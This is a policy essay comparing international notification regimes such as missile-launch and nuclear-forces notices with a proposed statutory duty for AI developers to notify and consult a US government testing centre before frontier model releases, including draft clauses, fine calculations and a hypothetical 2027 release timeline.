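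China has no such agreement with the United States. On 6 July 2026 it launched a missile from a submarine into the Pacific. It had notified several countries, but the State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and had too little detail. In August, 41 countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches*. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political and said his country's earlier notices had been voluntary. China also does not belong to the Hague Code of Conduct, under which 145 countries announce launches. The code sets no deadline, so even a member could give very short notice without breaking it.

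### Why some notices continue

One explanation for this record is that states keep giving notice when the other side does too, when the burden is small, and when the receiver can check what it is told. The cases fit this explanation fairly well.

| Notice | Do both sides owe it? | Is it cheap to give? | Can the receiver check it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the River Uruguay | Yes | No, it can delay a project | Yes, once building starts | Uruguay skipped it |
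| Consular rights | Yes, but the police gain nothing | Yes | Usually only later | Police often missed it |
| Disease outbreaks | Yes, but outbreaks strike unevenly | No, it can bring travel bans | Partly | Often late |
| Military exercises | Yes | Not for a country planning an attack | Partly | Russia avoided observers |
| Nuclear forces under New START | Yes | Less so in wartime | Yes, with inspections | Stopped in 2023 |
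| Missile launches | Yes | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Continues |

The two kinds of nuclear notice make the best comparison because the same governments exchanged both during the same war. A notice about where bombers are based is more sensitive than a launch notice, which reveals little because the other side's satellites would detect the missile soon after take-off. Ukrainian drones struck Russian bomber bases in December 2022, and Putin accused the West of helping when he suspended New START. The treaty's notices had also become harder to check because inspections had halted.

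Launch notices also protect the sender, so a government that gives notice of a missile test may be doing so more to protect itself than to keep a promise. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, told the state news agency that the notices reduce the risk of a test being mistaken for a nuclear attack (TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026)). Something close to this happened in January 1995. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the radar crews, and the resulting alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

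The consular cases fit this explanation less well. Giving notice took little effort, and the United States wanted other countries to do the same for arrested Americans. But a police officer in Houston gained nothing when an officer in Mexico City followed the rule, and nobody punished him for forgetting it. An exchange between governments gives little incentive to the people who have to send the notice, unless sending it is part of their job, as at the nuclear centres.

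Six kinds of notice are too few to show which condition matters most. China gave the United States short notice, and it has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States. This suggests that a reciprocal agreement helps, but China may just trust Russia more.

### Companies are easier to punish

A government has powers over a company that no state has over another. It can demand documents, fine the company, bar its products and prosecute its managers. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its acceptance for consular disputes after *Avena*. A developer can't withdraw from a national court's jurisdiction while it does business in the country. State officials also often have immunity, which a developer's managers lack. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders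 pledged to uphold officials' immunity in international courts, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

But most of these powers depend on a law that requires the notice. If a developer has only pledged to give notice, the government is in much the same position as a state whose treaty partner has stopped sending notices. It can complain, stop cooperating, or turn to some other power, as the Commerce Department did with export law in June 2026.

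The government may have less to withhold from a developer than one state has to withhold from another. Russia and the United States each wanted the other's notices, but a developer does not need the government to announce models in return. Officials can offer other things, such as help with testing or warnings about foreign hackers, but a developer with its own security team may not value these enough to delay a release. Officials would also probably want to warn it about hackers anyway.

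A developer that expects officials to respond to a notice by suspending the model is closer to South Africa's position in 2021. It has a reason to keep testing for another month before officially concluding that the model is dangerous, and a rule that sets the deadline from the company's own assessment would allow that delay. A company could also divide one large improvement into several updates, each too small to require notice, much as an army can divide a large exercise into smaller ones.

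A law can also deal with the problem that the consular cases revealed. When a company has only pledged to notify the government, its chief executive may be sincere, but the engineer who releases an update may never have heard of the pledge, and officials may first learn of the update when customers do. If a statute requires the notice, the company can be liable no matter who forgot it, so its managers have good reason to make giving notice part of someone's job.

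## How can a notice or consultation duty be drafted so that it can be enforced?

An authority can enforce a notice or consultation duty if dated records show whether the company has met it, and if a court can stop the release when it has not. Many voluntary pledges fail on both counts. Suppose a company promises this:

> The developer will endeavour to inform the government before major releases. It will discuss serious concerns with officials where appropriate.

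The company could phone one friendly official an hour before a launch and claim to have kept its promise. The word "endeavour" excuses a failed attempt. The company decides which releases are "major" and which concerns are "serious", and the promise does not cover a model that only its own staff use. The numbered paragraphs below redraft the clause for an American statute. Each prevents a way of avoiding the duty, and each has a drawback.

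### Which models and events the duty covers

> 1. This duty applies to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and to any model that exceeds a danger threshold on tests issued by the agency. The developer must run those tests before each event in paragraph 2.

A duty to notify or consult can apply when training a model takes more than a set number of operations, which a company can count fairly easily. But a small model trained to imitate a larger one may stay below that limit and still be dangerous, so a test result can also trigger the duty. The duty must require the company to run the tests, because it could otherwise avoid this trigger by not testing. Testing takes specialist time for every model that might qualify, and the company and the government will argue about which result should trigger the duty.

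The agency also has to know how to measure the danger. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's blueprint for a federal law, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The risks it lists include loss of human control and AI that speeds up its own development. Khan (2026), in a critique of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that there is no accepted way to measure either, and that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", on which several of its duties depend. She compares the blueprint to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A drafter could start with hacking, which American and British agencies already test for, and let the agency add other dangers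 as the tests improve.

Smaller developers fear that such rules favour large ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that, after the White House presented its unpublished review framework in August, small and open-source laboratories worried that customers would turn to "government-approved" closed models. Khan likens audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it catches up with the leaders. If a notice cost $5 million to prepare, it would take 5 per cent of a $100 million annual turnover but less than 0.01 per cent of a $60 billion one. Exempting small companies would be a poor answer, because their models can be just as dangerous. The agency could instead publish its procedures and pay for small companies' tests, though taxpayers would then bear the cost of testing.

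> 2. The events are (a) using the model inside the company for anything except testing it; (b) giving it to anyone outside the company, except up to 20 testers who pay nothing; (c) releasing an update that scores at least ten points higher on a danger test than the last version the agency reviewed, or that weakens a safeguard; and (d) publishing the weights, even if the model is already on sale.

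Item (a) covers a company that uses a model for months to write software or design its successor before any customer sees it. It would require developers to reveal secret projects earlier than they do now. The limit in item (b) stops a company from calling its first 500 customers "testers", but it also reduces useful outside testing.

For updates, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a new public report after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature that makes another risk assessment necessary. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a clearer test, under which a company must publish a new safety document if a model is materially more capable in a named area of risk than any the company has deployed, or has materially weaker safeguards. Item (c) adds a number and a fixed point of comparison to that test, so that a company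 cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a large change into small updates. If three updates each raise the score by four points, the third requires a notice because the total has reached 12, even though no single update reaches ten. The drawback is that the company must test every update, including the small, frequent ones through which developers often find and fix faults.

Without item (d), a company could put a model on its own servers, observe the waiting period and publish the weights a week later. Khan adds that incident reporting does not suit open-weight models, because the developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. Item (d) burdens open developers, but the agency could exempt those whose model is no more capable than one anybody can already download.

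> 3. The duty applies to any company that offers the model to people in this country, wherever the company has its headquarters.

Some developers might threaten to move abroad. Paragraph 3 removes much of the benefit of moving, since a company in Singapore would have the same duty if it sold to American customers. It could still launch elsewhere first, and an American bank might then get the model a month after its foreign competitors. The paragraph would also do little about a foreign laboratory that publishes weights and has no business in the United States. Nolan describes the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as the ones Washington worries about most. OpenAI suggests that federal agencies should refuse to use frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A foreign developer could lose government sales as a result, but private citizens could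 still download the model. The objection about foreign competition is therefore weak for hosted models and fairly strong for open weights.

### What the company must send, and to whom

> 4. The developer must file a notice with the Commerce Department's testing centre at least 30 days before an event in 2(b) or 2(c), and 60 days before an event in 2(d). For internal use under 2(a), the notice is due by the day the use begins. The centre must pass each notice to its technical staff within one working day.

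With a notice period of a fixed number of days, a company can't wait until an hour before launch to call. Naming one office to receive the notice prevents a company from telling an ally in the White House and then claiming that "the government" knew. The duty to pass the notice on is meant to avoid the mistake Churchill made in 1945, when he kept a decision about the atomic bomb from almost everyone who might have advised him. That duty requires the centre to keep qualified staff available all year.

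Politicians disagree about which agency should be the recipient. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would send models to the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency, where she says AI governance "can be seen and questioned". The Commerce Department is the better recipient for notices because Congress and the press can supervise it more easily. But it would need the NSA's help with classified tests, and Khan says the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for this do not yet exist in usable form.

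> 5. The notice must give the planned date, the intended users, the safeguards and the results of all danger tests, including unfavourable ones. It must also include a digital fingerprint of the weights and provide access to the model for testing. The executive who can stop the launch must sign it. The centre has two working days to list anything missing and may do so only once. The waiting period begins when the notice is complete.

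A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This makes it harder for a company to submit one model and release another. The signature stops senior managers from claiming later that they did not know. The centre can also keep some of its tests secret, as the NSA does with its benchmark, and run them itself.

The limit on requests prevents the government from repeatedly restarting the period by asking for one more document. The main drawback of paragraph 5 is that the company must finish the model a month before launch. Fixing a fault found on day 12, for example, would change the fingerprint. The centre should accept a corrected version without restarting the period if it does no worse on the danger tests.

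> 6. Officials may use the notice only to assess the dangers covered by paragraph 1, and may share it only with people who need it for that purpose. Public-records laws do not apply to it. The centre must log every access, and must test the model on the developer's own servers unless a classified test makes this impossible.

Developers reasonably fear leaks, because each new copy of a model is another that could be stolen. Testing on the developer's servers avoids most of that risk, but officials then depend on equipment the company controls. The fingerprint and auditor in paragraph 12 provide a partial check. Paragraph 6 can't prevent a dishonest official from telling a friend the launch date, so the statute should also make that a crime.

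A company can use secrecy to avoid embarrassment as well as to prevent theft. Khan warns that the OpenAI blueprint would let developers redact their public reports for reasons "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She recommends that a regulator also receive an unredacted copy and that someone have the power to settle disputes about redactions. Under paragraphs 5 and 6, the centre sees everything, so a company cannot cite trade secrets to hide a bad result from it.

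### The wait, and what happens if nobody answers

> 7. The developer may not go ahead with an event in 2(b), (c) or (d) until the waiting period ends or the centre clears it in writing. Until then, it may not make any commitment that would prevent it from delaying or changing the release.
>
> 8. The centre must answer at least ten days before the period ends. It must either say that it has no objection or make recommendations, with reasons that concern only the dangers covered by paragraph 1.
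>
> 9. If the centre does not answer, the developer may go ahead when the period ends. The centre may extend the period once, by up to 30 days, if it states which tests are unfinished. Any longer delay needs a court order.

The standstill in paragraph 7 doesn't apply to internal use, because banning internal use would stop the developer's own researchers from working with the model. The White House framework reportedly limits employees' access during its 30-day review, which could be more disruptive than a delay in sales.

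The default rule in paragraph 9 matters most when CAISI is overworked. OpenAI's proposal would let CAISI evaluate models and recommend changes, but "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model "without penalty". Developers would have to publish the findings and how they had responded. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes a comment pointing out that the proposal leaves unclear what should happen if tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to release.

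Khan concludes that these terms make "mandatory" evaluation closer to advisory. She thinks disclosure combined with liability for severe harm would work for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She adds that evaluation would restrain companies least when the evaluator had the fewest staff. If CAISI could finish two full evaluations in 30 days and four developers filed in the same week, two of the models would reach the public without a full evaluation. A developer with something to hide could wait for a busy week to file. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In this example, an extra 30 days would let CAISI finish all four evaluations.

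The Gottheimer bill combines notice and a waiting period with something close to a consent requirement. The NSA would have 30 days to respond, with a possible 30 more, and a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

OpenAI has a good reason for rejecting a veto. Khan herself considers it legitimate to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and a release. Paragraph 9 keeps that protection because the waiting period ends without anyone's permission, but it gives a short-staffed evaluator a second month. Some developers will therefore wait 60 days because of the government's staffing problems. Congress could limit these delays by requiring the centre to report every extension.

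Officials might also abuse the waiting period for political ends. Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a government that can delay a developer's revenue can extract concessions. It might begin by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where regulators turned a registration rule into a licensing system by withholding approval. He would rather keep CAISI's voluntary tests.

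His argument is strongest against a consent requirement, but a standstill also gives officials some leverage, because they could clear a friendly company in three days and make a critic wait for 30. Paragraph 8 prohibits political reasons, but an official can give a technical reason to hide a political one. The centre should therefore publish how long each company waited and apply the same written test for early clearance to all of them. Anthropic also suggests that the agency should have to treat equally capable models alike, act only on listed violations, and perhaps ask a court for any remedy.

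As a further safeguard, the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might have blocked the export-control letter to Anthropic in June 2026, although the Commerce Department could have replied that it was acting on other grounds.

### What makes it consultation

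The first nine paragraphs create a duty to notify and wait. A company could still ignore the centre's recommendations and release the model on day 31. To create a consultation duty, the drafter has to add something like this:

> 10. Before release, the developer must answer each recommendation in writing. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and evidence. The executive who signed the notice must sign the answer, and the centre must have three days to respond before the release.

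Consultation is more than notice if officials get enough information to form a view and enough time to express it, and if the company considers that view and explains in writing any departure from it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary must consult an under secretary before making the findings for an emergency order, but does not need the under secretary's agreement.

A court can check from the file what information the company gave and when. It is harder to prove that managers considered the advice, because nobody can see whether they had already made up their minds. The ban on irreversible commitments in paragraph 7 and a duty to give written reasons both help. Suppose the centre recommends blocking a function that helped testers break into a server. If the company answers "we take security seriously but disagree", that doesn't show that anyone looked at the problem. If it answers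 that the attack worked twice in 400 attempts and that a new filter stopped it both times, it has clearly considered the advice, even if the centre still disagrees.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar exchange between very large developers and their licensed auditors. A developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it would do about an auditor's recommendations, and the auditor would have seven days to say whether that plan was adequate. But the exchange could take place after the model's release. The OpenAI blueprint likewise requires developers to disclose how they responded to CAISI, but doesn't say they must do so before deployment, so a company could release the model first and give its reasons later.

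Written reasons for rejecting a government's advice add a legal risk, because victims' lawyers will look for them if the model later causes harm. Companies will therefore have lawyers write cautious answers, which may be less informative. But the risk also gives executives a good reason to accept sensible recommendations.

### Emergencies, records and employees

> 11. The developer may release a fix during the waiting period if users would face greater harm without it. The developer must tell the centre first and send its evidence within two days. A competitor's launch is not grounds for early release.

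Without an exception for urgent fixes, the law could stop a company from repairing a flaw that criminals were already using. A loose exception would let any company claim urgency. Requiring companies to send evidence soon afterwards discourages false claims, but the centre then needs someone on call at night.

> 12. The developer must keep its test results, launch approvals and messages with the centre for five years. Each year an auditor, whom the centre chooses and the developer pays, must compare these records with the notices.

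An auditor can discover that a company left an April test result out of its May notice. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would choose their own auditors for the annual check, although neither side could have a financial interest in the other and the fee could not depend on the result. A company could still replace an auditor who reported too many problems. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high.

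Few people are qualified to do this work. Khan argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might do the assessments itself sooner than it could build up a private industry. The work may also get harder, since more powerful models are harder to oversee, according to Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Developers would have to pay the fee and let another group of outsiders see their secrets.

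> 13. Any employee or contractor may report a suspected breach of this duty to the centre in confidence, whether or not the model is dangerous. The developer may not punish the person or forbid such reports by contract.

Employees may be the only people who know that a company is about to release a model without giving notice. CSIS found that neither New York's RAISE Act nor the Seoul commitments protect them. Khan considers this protection one of the easiest parts to legislate, because Congress can copy existing laws on corporate and financial misconduct. She warns that a law protecting only reports of undefined "severe risks" would be hard to use in a retaliation case. Under paragraph 13, an engineer has to prove only that she suspected a missing or false notice, not that a model could kill anyone. The centre will receive some mistaken reports, and investigating them will take time.

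### How large the fine must be

> 14. If a developer breaks paragraph 7, a court must halt the release on proof of the dates alone, and the full waiting period then starts again. The developer is also liable to a fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or $50 million, whichever is higher.

Consider a company with an annual turnover of $60 billion whose new model would add 5 per cent to its revenue, or $3 billion a year. A 30-day delay costs it

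$3 billion × 30/365 ≈ $247 million,

or about $8.2 million a day. This assumes that the extra revenue starts in full on launch day, that serving customers costs nothing, and that the company never recovers the lost sales. It also assumes that the company cares only about money and would pay any fine at once. The company will then wait if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds $247 million.

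| Fine for skipping the 30 days | Total | Chance of paying it above which waiting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million once | $1 million | None, since even a certain fine is too small |
| $1 million a day | $30 million | None, since even a certain fine is too small |
| $10 million a day | $300 million | 82 per cent |
| 3 per cent of turnover | $1.8 billion | 14 per cent |

A Senate bill, S. 2938, would set a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, according to the unofficial copy on congress.wiki. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called this high enough to "bite even the sector's largest companies". The minimum fine is about an eighth of what the company in this example earns from its new model each day. The actual fine could be larger, but a company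 deciding whether to wait could not be sure that it would be.

The 14 per cent figure depends on the assumptions. If only half of the new revenue is profit, the delay costs $123 million, and a 7 per cent chance of the largest fine is enough to outweigh it. If a competitor launches during those 30 days and takes customers for good, the loss might reach $1 billion, and the chance would have to exceed 56 per cent. Slow courts also raise the necessary chance. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a fine of $1.8 billion payable in four years is worth about $1.2 billion today, which raises the original 14 per cent to 20 per cent.

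A fine set as a percentage of turnover deters large and small companies equally if a new model would raise their revenue by the same percentage, but it is too low to deter a startup that is growing very fast. If a company with $100 million in turnover expects a new model to bring in another $200 million a year, a 30-day delay costs it about $16 million, while a fine of 3 per cent of turnover is only $3 million. Paragraph 14 therefore sets a minimum fine of $50 million, which deters the startup if the chance of paying it exceeds one in three. That minimum could bankrupt a company that made an honest mistake, so a judge should be able to reduce it for a company that promptly reported its own error.

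### Why an order to stop can work better

A court order takes away the gain from breaking the rule if it keeps the model offline for the full 30 days after notice. Suppose the $60 billion company launches its model without giving notice. Five days later a judge orders the model offline, and the company files its notice that day, which starts the 30 days. It can relaunch on day 35, but it could have launched on day 30 if it had filed its notice at the start and waited. It gained five days of sales at the beginning and lost five at the end, so even a small fine makes the breach unprofitable. If the judge had kept the model offline only until day 30, the company would have kept the $41 million it earned in the first five days.

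How quickly a duty can be enforced depends on what the government has to prove. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to show a near-term danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want a power to block unsafe models. Experts could argue for weeks about whether a model is unsafe, but under paragraph 14 the judge only has to compare the date of the notice with the date of the launch.

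The FRONTIER Act makes a similar choice for its emergency orders. Once the government shows that someone has broken an order or is about to, the court must enforce it without requiring proof of irreparable harm. Wilful violators could also go to prison for up to ten years, which might deter an executive whose company could afford the fine.

Unlike a fine, halting a model can cut off customers who did nothing wrong, such as hospitals and banks that began using it days earlier. A judge could let existing customers keep a limited version while barring new customers, but the company would then keep part of its gain from the breach. Once the company has published the model's weights, a court can no longer halt the model's use and can only impose penalties.

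### One release under both clauses

The $60 billion company plans to launch a hosted model on 1 June 2027. In the company's own tests, the model broke into a practice network in 12 of 40 attempts, compared with 3 of 40 for the version it would replace.

| Date in 2027 | Two-sentence pledge | Rebuilt clause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | The company tells nobody | It files a notice |
| 5 May | | The centre points out a missing test result |
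| 7 May | | The company supplies it, and the 30 days begin |
| 27 May | | The centre recommends blocking one function for all users |
| 31 May | A vice-president phones an official at home on a public holiday | |
| 1 June | The company launches the model | The model is still waiting |
| 2 June | | The company agrees to block the function for new users, and gives written reasons for leaving it on for security firms |
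| 6 June | | The waiting period ends |
| 7 June | Government testers find the hacking ability | The company launches the model |

Under the pledge, officials learn about the danger six days after the public gets the model. The company can say that it endeavoured to inform them, and no court can do anything about it. Under the rebuilt clause, the centre has the test results for a month and persuades the company to make one change, though not everything it asked for. The launch is six days late, which costs about $49 million. The company could have avoided this by filing a complete notice on 2 May.

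Suppose instead that the company loses patience and launches on 1 June. The centre presents two dates to a court that morning, and on 3 June a judge orders the model offline and starts a new 30-day period. The company can relaunch on 3 July. It has gained two days of sales and lost 27, so it is about $205 million worse off, before any fine, than if it had waited until 6 June.

If the company planned to publish the weights on 1 June, a complaint that morning would be too late. The centre would need to hear earlier, perhaps from an engineer who saw the launch date on an internal calendar in late May and knew the 60 days had not ended. The centre could then use her report and the filing date to ask a judge to forbid publication while the weights were still on the company's servers.
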